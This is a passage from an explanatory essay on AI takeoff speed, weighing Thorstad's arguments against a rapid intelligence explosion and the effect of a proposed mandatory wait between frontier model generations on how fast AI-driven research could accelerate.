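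Thorstad's positive case is more mixed. Extraordinary claims do need strong evidence, but a takeoff could transform the world without faster-than-exponential growth over many orders of magnitude. Ideas do get harder to find. For example, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. But Thorstad accepts that this trend describes what a fixed amount of research achieves, not how much research AI systems could supply. The models of self-improvement already include the rising difficulty of finding ideas as β, so the dispute is about the size of that effect.

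On bottlenecks, Thorstad notes that if nine-tenths of a process can speed up and the rest cannot, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. This assumes that extra work on one part can never make up for a shortage in another. Under Tadepalli's less strict assumption, the limit is about 370 times. Even a tenfold speedup would allow a decade of research in a year. Similarly, Thorstad's argument from finite energy and materials rules out endless growth but does not determine how fast growth is at first.

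Thorstad also observes that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. By itself this is weak evidence against acceleration, because whether gains look linear depends on the scale used to measure them, as with chess ratings. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index also rise roughly linearly as computing power grows exponentially, but the loop would still sustain itself if each point raised research productivity by more than 15%.

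Together, Thorstad's arguments are a good reason to doubt any forecast that extends today's growth over many orders of magnitude, but a weaker reason to doubt several years of rapid progress. Genewein and colleagues agree that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, but say that nobody knows when the obstacles would begin to slow AI research.

### A mandatory wait between models

Governments could also slow the loop deliberately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. This would set a minimum generation time, which would rule out a singularity whatever the return to research.

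Its effect on speed would depend on how long the rest of the cycle took. If training took three months, a company could complete about four generations a year without the wait and two to two and a half with it. If each generation made AI three times as efficient, the annual gain would fall from about 80-fold to 9- to 14-fold. If AI cut training to a week, the company could complete 52 generations a year without the wait and about four or five with it. But the proposal covers only much stronger models, so a company could still use its current model for research during the wait, and might be able to release a series of smaller improvements without waiting.
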